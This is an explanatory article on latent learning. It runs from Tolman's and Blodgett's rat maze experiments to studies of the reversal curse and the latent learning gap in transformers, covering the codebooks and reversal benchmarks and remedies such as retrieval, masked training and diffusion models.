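# The latent learning gap in deep networks and episodic memory as a remedy

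## What latent learning is and how machines store what they learn

Latent learning is the learning of information that has no use in the present task but may be useful in a later one. Hugh Blodgett introduced the term in 1929 to describe how rats learned mazes, and Edward Tolman made the idea one of the main supports of his theory of behaviour. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) start from this animal work and extend the term to artificial neural networks, which they suggest lack the ability in most cases.

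### The maze experiments

The mazes of the period were chains of junctions. At each junction, one alley led onward and the other, called a "blind", was a dead end. The experimenter counted how many blinds a rat entered on its way from the start to a box at the far end. Nobody disputed that a hungry rat that ran such a maze once a day and found food in the box entered fewer blinds as the days went by.

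Blodgett gave some rats food in the box from the first day, some from the third and some only from the seventh. While the box was empty, the rats' errors fell only slowly. After the first meal there, errors dropped sharply, by far more than a single reward usually achieves, as Postman (1947) noted in a review of the field, *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*.

Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the design in 1930 and added a group of rats that never found food in the maze. Of the other two groups, one found food at the end every day and the other only from day 11 onward. All the rats were hungry and made one run a day.

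According to Ormrod (2008) in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*, if rats learned only through reward, the always-fed rats should have improved steadily and the never-fed rats should have stayed as bad as they began. The late-fed rats should have made no progress for ten days, then begun on day 11 the same slow improvement that the always-fed rats began on day 1. The always-fed rats did improve as expected, but the late-fed rats improved much faster than predicted. They first found food at the end of the day 11 run, so it could not affect their performance until day 12. Macmillan's textbook figure *Latent learning of a maze* shows that on day 12 they already ran as well as the always-fed rats, which had had eleven rewarded runs. Over the following days they made fewer errors than the always-fed group.

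Tolman and Honzik concluded that the late-fed rats had been learning the layout all along but had no reason to use it until there was food at the end. The rats that got no food also improved somewhat, which fits this conclusion less well because it suggests that some of their learning showed in their behaviour without any reward.

In a variant of the experiment, the food and water are in the maze from the start, but the rats are neither hungry nor thirsty. Lampinen and colleagues describe rats that ignored the food and water they passed, then rushed to the right place when they came back hungry or thirsty. Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt reported a similar result, with water at one end of a maze and food at the other. But they got a different result when the rats were thirsty during training. These rats spent twelve days in a Y-shaped maze. One arm always led to water. The other led to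 food for half the rats and to an empty box for the rest. Spence and Lippitt then let the rats drink their fill and tested them hungry. The rats kept going to the water side, and those that had found food in the other arm were no quicker to choose it than those that had found it empty. Spence and Lippitt's earlier report had already said that animals learn where food is when they want nothing in particular, but not when they are looking for something else.

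Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe an experiment that used a lever instead of a maze. Thirsty rats learned to press the lever for either plain water or a salt solution, when they had no need of salt. The experimenters later deprived both groups of salt and disconnected the lever, so pressing it produced nothing. The rats that had received the salt solution pressed more, so they must have registered the salt while thirst was driving them.

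### Why reward theorists had a problem

In the first half of the twentieth century, the dominant theories treated learning as the strengthening of connections between stimuli and responses. According to Edward Thorndike's law of effect, satisfaction after a response strengthens its connection to the situation, and discomfort weakens it. Postman summarized the law as "success stamps in and failure stamps out". Clark Hull turned this into a quantitative system in which each reward adds to a "habit strength", by smaller amounts as the habit nears its ceiling.

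If learning is the running total of past rewards, an unrewarded run adds nothing and the first reward adds one increment. Yet the late-fed rats improved in one step by an amount that should have taken many. Postman called latent learning, to the extent that experimenters had demonstrated it, a serious challenge to any such theory. Robert Leeper argued against the obvious defense, that the rats had some other reward in the empty maze, perhaps the satisfaction of exploring. He said such a reward should have strengthened exploring, not produced rats that ran to the goal with few errors once food appeared.

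Tolman distinguished learning from performance. A rat in a maze forms expectations about what leads to what, with or without reward. Tolman compared these expectations to a map. Reward determines which of them the rat acts on.

Reward theorists had a better reply than the textbook story suggests. In Hull's system, the tendency to make a response is the product of habit strength and drive. If H₁ is the strength of the habit of taking the correct alley, H₂ is the strength of the habit of entering the blind alley, and D is drive, then the rat's preference for the correct alley is D × (H₁ − H₂). Paul Meehl and Kenneth MacCorquodale proposed that H₁ becomes slightly stronger than H₂ even without food. When the rat finds food, the maze itself begins to arouse a drive for food, which raises D. The preference then jumps even though neither habit has changed, so a sudden improvement alone doesn't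 prove that the rat has a map.

Philip Jensen (1957), in *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, tested where such a head start might come from. Rats that had spent six hours exploring a maze with dead ends later outperformed rats that had never been in it. When he removed the dead ends during exploration, the advantage disappeared, which suggests that the explorers had mainly learned to avoid cramped dead ends. His groups were small (21 rats in each of the first two studies, 50 in a third), so the missing advantage is weak evidence. His survey of the literature is more useful. Experiments that introduced food only after the rats knew the maze mostly agreed with one another, while those that kept food or water in the maze when the rats had no use for it gave highly contradictory results.

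Other work has qualified these findings without overturning them. Postman mentions that Reynolds repeated Blodgett's experiment and found no latent learning, though at least half a dozen other repetitions did find it. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) recounts that the effect survived when doors kept the rats from retracing their steps, but that how rats first become familiar with a maze considerably affects how fast they learn once there is a reward. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Robert Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and objected to the persistent claim in them that the experiments prove beyond doubt that learning needs no reinforcement. It seems that rats often do better later because of experience that brought them no food at the time, but how they do it is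 less settled.

### Two places to hold information

The machines discussed here are mostly transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. In a language model, tokens are words or pieces of words, but they can also stand for images or an agent's moves in a maze. The transformer computes the probabilities through a long series of multiplications and additions involving a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Information can therefore reach the output from either the input sequence or the weights.

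One place a network can store what it learns is its weights, also called parameters. Training changes the weights, which then stay fixed from one use to the next. Storing experience this way is called *parametric learning*. Every training document adjusts the same weights, so the effects of millions of documents are mixed together and a program can't look up any single document by its address.

The other place is the current input, or *context*. At each position in the sequence, a mechanism called attention lets the network draw on any earlier position. The content of the tokens determines how much each one contributes. For example, a user can define an invented word in the input and ask for a sentence that uses it. The network can use the definition without any change to its weights, which is called *in-context learning*. In-context learning works on the exact wording of the input, but once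 the definition is no longer there, the network has no record of it.

### How training changes the weights

Language models get most of their training from *next-token prediction*, also known as autoregressive prediction. For a document made up of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the network gives a probability p to each token in light of the ones before it. The training program adds up a penalty, the loss:

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

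The loss L is zero if the network gave every actual token a probability of 1, and it grows as those probabilities shrink. The program works out how a small change in each weight would affect L, moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers L, and goes on to the next batch of text. Facts in a document affect the weights only through L, by helping to predict the tokens that came next.

*Fine-tuning* is further training, after the long first stage, on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. Developers use it to give a model a new skill or a particular manner, and researchers use it to insert a few made-up facts and see what the model does with them. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it counts as parametric learning.

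Networks that act, such as agents that find their way through simulated mazes, often learn by one of two other methods. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent tries actions and receives rewards. Dolan and Dayan describe this in terms of states the agent can be in, actions available in each state, transitions between states, and utilities that measure how good or bad each state is. The aim is to find a policy, a choice of action for every state, that yields as much utility as possible over the long run. The simplest versions make actions more probable when high reward followed them, which is close to how Thorndike thought cats and rats learn.

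*Behavioural cloning* trains a network without reward. Developers record an expert doing the task, then train the network to give a high probability to whatever the expert did at each step. This amounts to next-token prediction where the predicted tokens are actions.

Psychologists' definition of latent learning as "learning without reward" needs some adjusting for machines, because a network trained by behavioural cloning or next-token prediction never receives a reward. The loss steers its learning instead. Lampinen and colleagues therefore define latent learning by relevance, as learning information that is irrelevant to the current task but might be useful for a different one. A network in training always has a current task, so it is more like Spence and Lippitt's thirsty rat on its way to the water than the sated rat wandering past the food. The animal evidence is most contradictory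 for cases like the thirsty rat's, so it would be a mistake to assume that animals learn latently with ease in that situation.

### Bringing old experience back

People can also use the past by recalling a particular occasion. The psychologist Endel Tulving gave the name *episodic memory* to the system that stores dated personal events and their relations in time and space. Morales-Calva and Leal (2024), in *Tell me why*, summarise its content as the what, where and when of an experience. For example, someone who falls ill can think back to yesterday's walk and realise that there was a pharmacy beside the station, even if they had never taken any interest in pharmacies. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that some latent learning in animals works like this, partly because damage to the brain region that includes the hippocampus impairs such learning in some experiments.

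In machines, an episodic memory is a store of individual past experiences kept whole, such as documents or records of what an agent observed and did. The term does not imply conscious recollection. *Retrieval* searches the store for items likely to be relevant to the current input and copies them into the context. The best-known version is retrieval-augmented generation, which Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020. Their system looked up Wikipedia articles and placed them before the question in the model's input. The model could then attend to the full text of an article that had barely affected its weights during training.

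Retrieval would add little if the weights already held everything useful in a training experience, so it matters whether a network keeps, in a form it can use later, information that its training contained but never required. Suppose an agent learns by behavioural cloning to reach a red door, and passes a fountain every time. The weights may well encode something about the fountain, because "turn left at the fountain" helps to predict the expert's next move. But a habit of turning left at the fountain doesn't help an agent that starts somewhere else and has to find the fountain. Similarly, a sentence saying that town A lies north of town B also implies that B lies south of A, but predicting the words of that sentence never requires the implied fact.

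## How the gap is defined and measured

Suppose a network trained on the sentence "town A lies north of town B" gives the wrong answer when asked what lies north of B. It may never have memorised the sentence, it may be unable to handle questions about compass directions, or it may have both the fact and the skill but fail to combine them. Only the last is a failure of latent learning, so Lampinen and colleagues needed a definition that singles it out and experiments that exclude the other two.

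### The formal sketch

In their sketch, x is an input sequence, such as the sentences of a document, and t is a task cue, an input that indicates what to do with x, such as a question about the document. The function f gives the correct output for any x and t, so f(x, t) is the right answer to that question. The model trains on the whole sequence [x, t, f(x, t)] by next-token prediction. For an agent in a maze, x is the name of the maze plus everything the agent has seen and done so far, t is the object it has to reach, and f(x, t) is the best next move.

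The same answer can be correct for many inputs. For example, the answer to "Who taught Aristotle?" is Plato whether or not a text about the two of them comes before the question. Lampinen and colleagues write x′ for any other input that has the same correct answer, so that f(x′, t) = f(x, t). This input can be the same fact in other words, another route to the same spot in a maze, or empty. Because of this redundancy, it is reasonable to hope for transfer, since a model that learned the answer with x in its context could in principle give the same answer with x′.

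Let t′ be a different task that would also make sense with x. The model has learned t′ from other examples, but its training never paired t′ with x. Lampinen and colleagues claim that training on [x, t, f(x, t)] does not, in general, store the answer f(x′, t′) in the weights in a form the model can use when x is no longer in the context. They expect this to hold even for a model that could predict from x that t′ was a likely question, and that would answer t′ correctly with x in the context.

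The training loss shows how this could happen. For one sequence, it splits into three parts:

L = −log p(x) − log p(t | x) − log p(f(x, t) | x, t)

The parts penalise poor predictions of the document, of the question and of the answer. A later test of t′ without the document depends on a different probability:

p(f(x′, t′) | x′, t′)

No part of L contains it, so training on this sequence doesn't directly increase it. That argument is only suggestive, because L also omits the probability of a correct answer to the *original* question without the document, p(f(x′, t) | x′, t), and models usually get that question right. It's hard to tell without an experiment whether a weight change that improves one prediction will also improve another.

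The claimed gap is compatible with many kinds of generalisation. After training on enough documents and questions, a model can answer the same kind of question about a new document if that document is in its context. A model also learns associations among inputs, cues and outputs, which can be enough for it to handle a combination it never trained on. In the simplest case, every question about a document has the same answer, so a model that has seen a few of the questions can answer the rest correctly. Associations can also be enough when two cues mean the same thing or a task has only a few possible outputs.

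The claim covers only tasks t′ that are "sufficiently different" from what the model trained on, and the sketch has no measure of difference. This seems to be its weakest point. If a model did answer t′ from its weights, one could always reply that t′ was too similar to t, or that some association revealed the answer. To make the claim testable, researchers have to decide before training which items count as latent, and build the data so that associations don't reveal them.

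Lampinen and colleagues intend the formalization to guide intuition and leave a full account to future work. That account would have to handle ordinary text, which doesn't divide neatly into three parts. A line of dialogue in a novel may be at once an observation, a hint about what comes next, and part of the text the model has to predict. Besides giving the same output for different inputs, the function f may have other regularities that help a model with a latent task.

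### Plato and Aristotle in four conditions

In the worked example, x is the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" and x′ is an empty context. The trained task t is the question "Who did Plato teach?" and the latent task t′ is "Who taught Aristotle?" Combining the two contexts with the two questions gives four conditions.

| Condition | Input | Context | Question | Correct answer | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
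| Forward, with context | [x, t] | "Plato taught Aristotle." | "Who did Plato teach?" | Aristotle | Right |
| Forward, without context | [x′, t] | None | "Who did Plato teach?" | Aristotle | Right |
| Reversed, with context | [x, t′] | "Plato taught Aristotle." | "Who taught Aristotle?" | Plato | Right |
| Reversed, without context | [x′, t′] | None | "Who taught Aristotle?" | Plato | Usually wrong |

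The forward test with context uses the training format. The model can copy the name from the sentence or recall it from its weights, so a correct answer is only weak evidence of either ability. A wrong answer would mean that training had failed at something basic, which would make the other three results uninformative.

If the model still answers "Aristotle" after the sentence is removed, the fact is stored in its weights and the model can retrieve it in at least one way. Without this control, a wrong answer to "Who taught Aristotle?" might only mean that the model had never memorised the sentence.

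The "reversed with context" condition tests whether a model can reverse a statement that is in its context. The model has to interpret "who taught", consider Plato as a possible answer and work out that the sentence implies it. According to *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025), it is well known that large language models can do this. A model that couldn't would also fail when working from memory, but for reasons unrelated to how it stores facts.

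The last condition tests the same skill and the same fact, but the fact is only in the weights. If the model passes the three controls and fails here, failure to learn the fact or the task is no longer a good explanation. One can then measure the gap as accuracy in the reversed condition with the sentence in the context minus accuracy in the reversed condition without it.

A right answer in the fourth condition is harder to interpret than a wrong one, because a model can sometimes give it without latent learning. Plato and Aristotle would make a poor real experiment because the web contains the fact in both directions many times, so a model trained on web text could have learned either answer directly. A model might also guess "Plato" because the two names often occur together. A fair test needs facts that appear in only one direction in the training data and enough possible answers that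 a lucky guess is unlikely.

Models whose developers changed the training method to fix the problem add a further complication. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* reports that models answer reversed questions accurately only if training explicitly made them predict the source entity (here, Plato). Measurements inside the networks are consistent with their storing "Plato taught Aristotle" and "Aristotle's teacher was Plato" as two separate entries, and showed little sign of a single fact that works in both directions. Such a model passes the fourth condition because its training required it to predict Plato as well as Aristotle, so the reversed fact was no longer latent by the formal definition.

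### The codebooks benchmark

Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on data they generated themselves, to control exactly what each model had seen. The models therefore could not have learned the answers from earlier training. The networks were small, generally with 12 layers, and the researchers trained each one four times to see how much the results varied.

In the codebooks benchmark, a model encodes sequences of symbols using codebooks, which are tables that map each input symbol to an output symbol. For example, if codebook 7 maps "sun" to K and "tree" to R, the model has to encode "tree sun tree" as R K R. There are 4,096 codebooks, each with its own identifier. They all use the same 40 input symbols, but each assigns them its own outputs from a shared pool of 128.

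Every training document begins with a codebook's identifier, and what follows takes one of three forms:

- a definition, which lists all 40 pairs of the codebook;
- an encoding, which gives a string of input symbols and then its coded version;
- a definition followed by an encoding.

Each codebook has one document of the first kind, 64 of the second and 64 of the third, for a total of 129 per codebook and 528,384 across all codebooks.

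In some codebooks, which the researchers call latent codebooks, certain pairs appear in the definitions but never in an encoding. Suppose "fish becomes B" is such a pair in codebook 7. The pair appears 65 times, once in the definition document and once in each of the 64 documents that combine a definition with an encoding. But none of the strings the model has to encode with codebook 7 contains "fish". The model does practice encoding "fish" with other codebooks, where the symbol has other outputs.

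The training loss covers every token in the definitions, so the network has to learn that codebook 7 pairs "fish" with B in order to predict that definition. If it later fails to use the pair, the reason isn't that the loss left the definition out.

The decisive test gives the model the identifier of a latent codebook and a string made only of held-out symbols, such as "fish", but not the codebook's definition. The model has to produce the coded string immediately, because writing out the definition first would put the pairs in its context, and the test would no longer depend on the weights alone.

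Four other tests serve as controls. In one, the model sees only the identifier and has to recite the definition, including the held-out pairs. This corresponds to the forward question without context. In another, the definition is in the context and the model has to encode strings of held-out symbols, which corresponds to the reversed question with context. In a third, the model has to learn a new codebook from a definition in its context and encode a string with it.

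In the remaining control, which has no counterpart in the Plato example, the model has to encode a new string with a latent codebook without seeing the definition. The string contains only symbols that the model has encoded with that codebook before, such as "tree" and "sun". The decisive test has the same task, codebook and layout, and differs only in that the training documents never used the pairs it tests. If the model passes the control, it can encode from memory with this codebook.

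### The simple reversals benchmark

The second benchmark is closer to the Plato example. It is loosely based on earlier tests of the *reversal curse*, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to answer questions that go from B to A. The facts concern 1,000 invented entities and 20 relations, each with an opposite. For example, "dax are fiercer than fep" implies "fep are meeker than dax".

Each entity has one target for each relation, which gives 20,000 forward facts and 20,000 reversed ones. The model trains on all the forward facts and 19,800 of the reversed ones, and is tested on the other 200. For each of these 200, the training data include the forward fact, such as "dax are fiercer than fep", but not the reversed one, "fep are meeker than dax".

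The researchers repeated each sentence several times but put random tokens before and after it, so that the model would not keep seeing the same sequence. One-eighth of the training sequences paired a fact with its reversal, which gave the model practice at reversing statements within a context. The 200 test facts were never paired this way.

This design gives the model ample evidence that "fiercer" and "meeker" are opposites, because training includes 99% of the reversals, an average of 990 for each relation. Training also includes almost every kind of sentence that the test could require. If the model has learned a general rule that it can apply to stored facts, the remaining 200 reversals should be easy.

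In one control, the model has to complete the forward versions of the 200 test facts with new random tokens around them. This checks that it has memorised the facts and not just the exact sequences. In another, the model has to produce the reversal with the forward fact in its context.

### What the ordinary transformers could and could not do

The transformers passed the controls on both benchmarks, so they could recall the information the latent tests required and use it when it was in the context. But they scored close to zero on the latent tests. The same kind of network did very well on the latent tests of both benchmarks when the researchers also put relevant training documents into its context.

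Random guessing would also score near zero. Guessing among the 128 possible outputs would get a codebook symbol right less than 1% of the time, and guessing among 1,000 entities would complete one reversal in a thousand. So if the networks got part of the way to the answer, it did not improve their scores.

The codebooks result is the more surprising of the two. With codebook 7, a network of this kind can encode "tree" and "sun" from memory and can recite that "fish" becomes B, but when it has to encode "fish", it can only guess. It seems to have learned the other pairs from the encoding examples, not from the definition, which contains all of them. Reciting a codebook and encoding with it apparently remain separate abilities in the weights, and the network connects them only when the definition is in its context.

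To test whether more training would help, Lampinen and colleagues trained ordinary transformers with much larger batches, so that each weight update drew on many more documents. These networks processed far more tokens in total, though many were repeats, and still showed no notable improvement on either latent test. This doesn't rule out that a much larger network or more varied data would help.

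The other two benchmarks in the study, one with more natural text and one with mazes, give less extreme results because a model can sometimes do fairly well on them through associations or exploration. Those strategies help little with codebooks and simple reversals, so results on these tasks are good evidence that the gap can exist but a poor guide to its size in ordinary use.

### How far the claim reaches

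Lampinen and colleagues accept that learning in the weights can generalise beyond the training data, and cite networks that have handled unfamiliar grammatical constructions and new causal structures. They describe the failure as "one particular mode of generalization", and suspect that the variety of the training data affects which kinds of generalisation a model achieves. An invented world with 1,000 entities and one sentence pattern is far less varied than the text that commercial language models learn from, so those models would not necessarily score near zero as well.

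Lampinen and colleagues published a version in June 2026, after peer review, that is somewhat more cautious than the one from November 2025. In the abstract, they now specify that the evidence comes from "controlled, synthetic benchmarks", and they changed the claim that retrieval methods "can complement" learning in the weights to "might complement". They also revised their claims and limitations in the introduction and discussion in response to reviewers.

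One could still object that the tests are unfair because training never required the networks to do what is tested. In the simple reversals data, a network can complete every sentence correctly by memorising 39,800 facts individually. Knowing how to reverse a fact only helps when both directions are in the same sequence, and there the network can read the first statement from the context while it predicts the second. It never has to retrieve a fact from its weights and reverse it.

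This is true, but it is also why the 200 missing reversals count as latent. Blodgett's rats had no need of the correct route either until there was food at the end of it. The objection does suggest looking for an explanation in how next-token prediction trains the weights when a fact appears in only one order.

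## Why learning a fact in one direction does not store the other

The reversal curse is the best understood case of the gap, partly because it is simple enough that researchers can work out on paper how a single training step changes the weights. It was first described in 2023, two years before Lampinen and colleagues applied the term "latent learning" to neural networks.

### The celebrity experiment

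Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, had GPT-4 invent celebrities so that no model could have read about them. One invented fact was that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". Thirty facts always appeared with the name first and thirty others with the description first, each in thirty paraphrases that kept the order. Another thirty appeared in both orders, so that the models could learn that such sentences are reversible. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama models on these sentences and asked about the facts in new wordings.

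When the description came before the name in training, the largest GPT-3 model gave the correct name from the description 96.7% of the time, but gave the correct description from the name 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, the model scored 50.0% in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse.

A model can score near zero and still have partly learned a fact, so Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the same data. They found no significant difference across twelve fine-tuning runs and four model sizes, so the models don't seem to have even partly learned the reversed facts. Models could reverse the same kind of sentence when it was in the context.

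GPT-4 showed a milder version of this failure with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't know how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training data.

Berglund and colleagues gave only a brief sketch of the cause. They called the weight update "myopic", meaning that it depends on how well the model predicts B from A, not on whether the model will ever have to predict A from B.

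### What one training step changes

The simplest model that predicts a next token is a table of scores. Let W[x, y] be the score of token y when the input is token x. The softmax function turns each row of scores into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(W[x, y]) / Σᵥ exp(W[x, v])

Training on the fact A→B means lowering the loss

L = −log p(B | A) = −W[A, B] + log Σᵥ exp(W[A, v])

This formula uses only scores in row A. The derivative of L with respect to W[A, B] is p(B | A) − 1, and with respect to any other score W[A, y] in that row it is p(y | A). The derivative with respect to any score in another row, including W[B, A], is zero.

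Suppose there are four tokens (A, B, C and D), all scores start at zero, and the step size is 1. Each token then has a starting probability of 0.25. One step subtracts the derivatives, which raises W[A, B] by 0.75 and lowers the other three scores in row A by 0.25 each.

| Input | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Score of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
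| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The new probability p(B | A) is e^0.75 / (e^0.75 + 3e^−0.25), or about 0.48. But p(A | B) is still 0.25, because row B has not changed. More steps bring p(B | A) arbitrarily close to 1 without changing row B.

Training the table on other facts in both directions wouldn't help. C→D and D→C change only rows C and D, so a table trained on 99% of all reversals would still be at chance on the remaining 1%. Training on B followed by something else, such as C, even lowers p(A | B).

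### From a table to a transformer

A transformer uses the same weights for many predictions instead of storing each pair of tokens separately, so an update for A→B could in principle also change B→A. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) calculated the size of this effect for two simplified models in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*.

In the first, each token has a fixed vector, and the score of y after x is xᵀΘy, where Θ is a matrix of trainable weights. A training step of size η on x→y adds η x(y − ȳ)ᵀ to Θ, where ȳ is the average of all token vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. The reversed score yᵀΘx therefore changes by

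η (y·x) ((y − ȳ)·x)

If the vectors x and y are at right angles, y·x is zero and the reversed score does not change. Random vectors with many dimensions are almost at right angles, so this model behaves almost like the table. Zhu and colleagues proved that, with enough dimensions, the training loss can become arbitrarily small while the loss on the reversed fact stays large. This holds even if the model trains on every other pair in both directions.

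The second model is a one-layer transformer that reads three-token sentences such as "A → B" or "B ← A". As training goes on, the probability of the right answer tends to 1 in the trained direction, but in the other direction it never rises above 1/M, where M is the vocabulary size, so the model does no better there than a random guess.

The proof assumes that each entity is a single token, the weights start at zero, and the last input token does not attend to itself. It also assumes that training adjusts certain products of weight matrices directly, as if each product were one free matrix. Under these assumptions, the prediction depends only on the first entity's row of a matrix, and the arrow does not appear in the formula. This model could not use the fact that "→" and "←" are opposites, however often its training demonstrated it. The theorem is good evidence about which weights the gradient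 changes, but it does not show whether a bigger network could learn the rule.

Zhu and colleagues trained a 24-layer transformer on 140 pairs in both directions and 60 pairs in only one direction. It learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on the 60 missing reversals. Inside the network, the scores for the missing direction stayed close to zero.

The argument also applies to latent information other than reversals. If a one-layer model learns A→B and B→C from separate sentences, neither update raises the score of C given A. Zhu and colleagues proved that the model can't infer C directly from A.

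### Word order and the meaning of relations

A model might also fail because it never learned that "father of" and "son of" are inverse relations. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated this cause from the effect of word order in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*. They trained small language models from scratch on invented families, and for some families the text gave each relation in only one direction.

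Models trained on sentences such as "A is the father of B" correctly answered over 95% of questions such as "Who is the son of A?" in favourable settings. These questions use a relation that the text never stated for the two people, but they go from A to B, as the training sentence does. The models were far less accurate on questions such as "Who is the father of B?", which use the same word as the training sentence but go from B to A. The same gap appeared for symmetric relations such as "friend", although these have no inverse relation to learn. It nearly disappeared for facts about people's jobs, which the training text gave in both orders.

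The models had learned what the relations mean and could apply this even to facts stored in their weights, as long as the question started with the entity that had come first in training. Word order seems to be the main obstacle, as one would expect if training had filled row A and left row B empty.

### Training a model to fill in blanks

If models fail at reversal because nothing in training requires them to predict A from B, the direct remedy is to train them to do so. Developers can add reversed copies of the training text, as Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) did in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, or change the training objective. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) contains early evidence that the objective matters. On one of the celebrity reversals, GLM, which was trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80%, while Llama scored 0%.

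In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Julian Coda-Forno, Jane Wang and Arslan Chaudhry tested two objectives of this kind. In *masked language modelling*, the training program hides some tokens and the network predicts them from the words on both sides. The other method keeps next-token prediction but puts a copy of the sentence, with some words hidden, before the full sentence. To predict the full sentence, the network has to work out the hidden words from the copy.

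The training data left out some reversals, as in the simple reversals benchmark, and models trained with ordinary next-token prediction again scored near zero on them. In the table, the "source" is the entity that comes first in the training sentence (A in "A is B").

| Dataset | Masked language modelling | Copy with hidden words | Source never a prediction target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reversals | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
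| Nonsense entities | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

In the last two rows, masked language modelling used BERT-Large, which has 340 million weights, while the other method used a version of Gemma-3 with 4 billion. The difference between their results may therefore come from the models as much as from the objectives.

In the last column, the researchers still hid other words but never the source, and the ability disappeared completely. Hiding A in "A is B" makes the network predict A from B, so the gradient reaches row B of the score table. Hiding only B or the relation word does not change that row.

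Hiding the source was necessary but not always enough. Coda-Forno and colleagues varied which words they hid in the simple reversals. The method with copies had some success as long as they hid the source some of the time, but masked language modelling worked reliably only if they hid both source and target.

A masked model trained with B visible at every step scored 0% on the forward question, where A was present and B was missing. It seems that a network can use a word constantly as evidence without learning to produce it as an answer.

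This still doesn't explain the codebooks result, because those networks had to predict the held-out outputs when they recited the definitions. So during training, a network apparently has to predict a token from an input similar to the one in the test, not just from any input.

Coda-Forno and colleagues used deliberately wrong prompts to test whether the masked models had learned only that A and B go together. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", the models had to complete "glon are more dangerous than". They never answered "femp", so they were taking the relation into account.

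### One fact or two entries

A model that answers in both directions might store a fact once and use it for both questions, or store it twice, once for each question. To distinguish these possibilities, Coda-Forno and colleagues examined the networks' internal activity, the lists of numbers that a network computes on its way to an answer. They recorded this activity at the point where the model fills in the missing entity, once for the forward version of a fact and once for the reversed version. Then they measured the angle between the two lists and averaged it over 20 facts.

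With both training methods, the network's activity for a fact was far from its activity for the reversal. On its own, this is weak evidence against a single shared entry. The activity was recorded just before the network produced B in one case and A in the other, so it would probably have differed even if both answers came from the same entry.

The researchers therefore also looked for a consistent difference between how a network represents a fact and how it represents the reversal. Some relations between words show such a consistent difference. In many networks, subtracting the numbers that represent "man" from those that represent "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting those for "woman" from those for "queen". If reversal worked this way, the differences between facts and their reversals would share a recognisable pattern. To test this, they trained a simple linear classifier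 to distinguish these differences from the differences between facts that were not reversals of each other.

For models trained on copies with hidden words, the classifier couldn't distinguish a reversal from a jump to an unrelated fact. For masked language models, it mostly couldn't distinguish a reversal from a jump to another fact about the same source. This is why Coda-Forno and colleagues favour two entries for both kinds of model. (Their text contradicts itself on which method groups facts about the same source more tightly, so not much should rest on that detail.)

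A linear classifier can miss a more complicated mapping. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) suggests that this is a serious limit. The paper tested models that had escaped the reversal curse for two kinds of structure. The test for fixed steps, in which each relation is the same shift from one entity's representation to another's, succeeded only for "husband" and "wife" and scored near zero on all other relations. The test for *bilinear* structure, in which each relation is a matrix used to score how well two entities fit together, succeeded on every relation. Models that had the curse scored near zero on the bilinear test.

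One can use such a matrix in either direction, so a network that has one could in principle store a fact once and answer both questions from it. These were different networks with different training data, and an association between the structure and the ability doesn't prove that one causes the other. Still, the absence of a fixed step is not enough to show that a network holds two entries.

### Masked diffusion models

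Two lines of work from 2026 make stronger claims for particular fixes. One concerns *masked diffusion models*, which write a text by filling in a sequence of blanks over several rounds. They learn by restoring texts in which a random share of the tokens is hidden.

Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, point out that using words on both sides of a blank does not fully explain why masked diffusion models escape the curse. Training on "A is B" with A hidden teaches the model to restore A when the blank is to the left of B. In the reversed question, "B is" followed by a blank, the blank is to the right of B, an arrangement the model has never trained on.

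Jeon and colleagues distinguish what the model stores from how it retrieves it. In a one-layer model, token B contributes α × W[B, A] to the score of A, where W[B, A] is the strength of B as evidence for A and α is the attention weight from the blank to B. Many current models encode position in a way that affects only attention, so moving B to the other side of the blank changes α but not W[B, A]. They proved that training with A hidden increases W[B, A], and that this part of the update also reduces the loss on the reversed question. They also proved, under idealised assumptions, that attention in the two arrangements is positively correlated.

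One test used one-layer models trained on strings in which a lowercase letter always came before its capital. The models then had to supply the lowercase letter when the capital came first. Diffusion models were right 34% to 56% of the time, depending on string length, while ordinary left-to-right models scored 0%.

Changing only how the model encodes position had a large effect on accuracy in the reverse direction. For strings of ten tokens, this accuracy was 11.5% with an encoding that mixes position into the stored evidence, 43.1% with the rotary encoding common in current language models, and 99.8% with an encoding that only adds a distance bias to the attention scores. These results are good support for the theory, which predicts this order.

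The model does transfer what it learned, because it can use evidence from B in an arrangement it never trained on. But masked training doesn't give it a single fact that it can use in both directions. Predicting A from B uses W[B, A], while predicting B from A uses a different cell, W[A, B]. Masked training fills both cells because it sometimes hides A and sometimes B. The transfer is compatible with two separate entries, each of which works on both sides of the blank. The letter strings also contain no relation words, and Jeon and colleagues say their theory doesn't cover how a model learns which relations are inverses or how it avoids reversing sentences that shouldn't be reversed.

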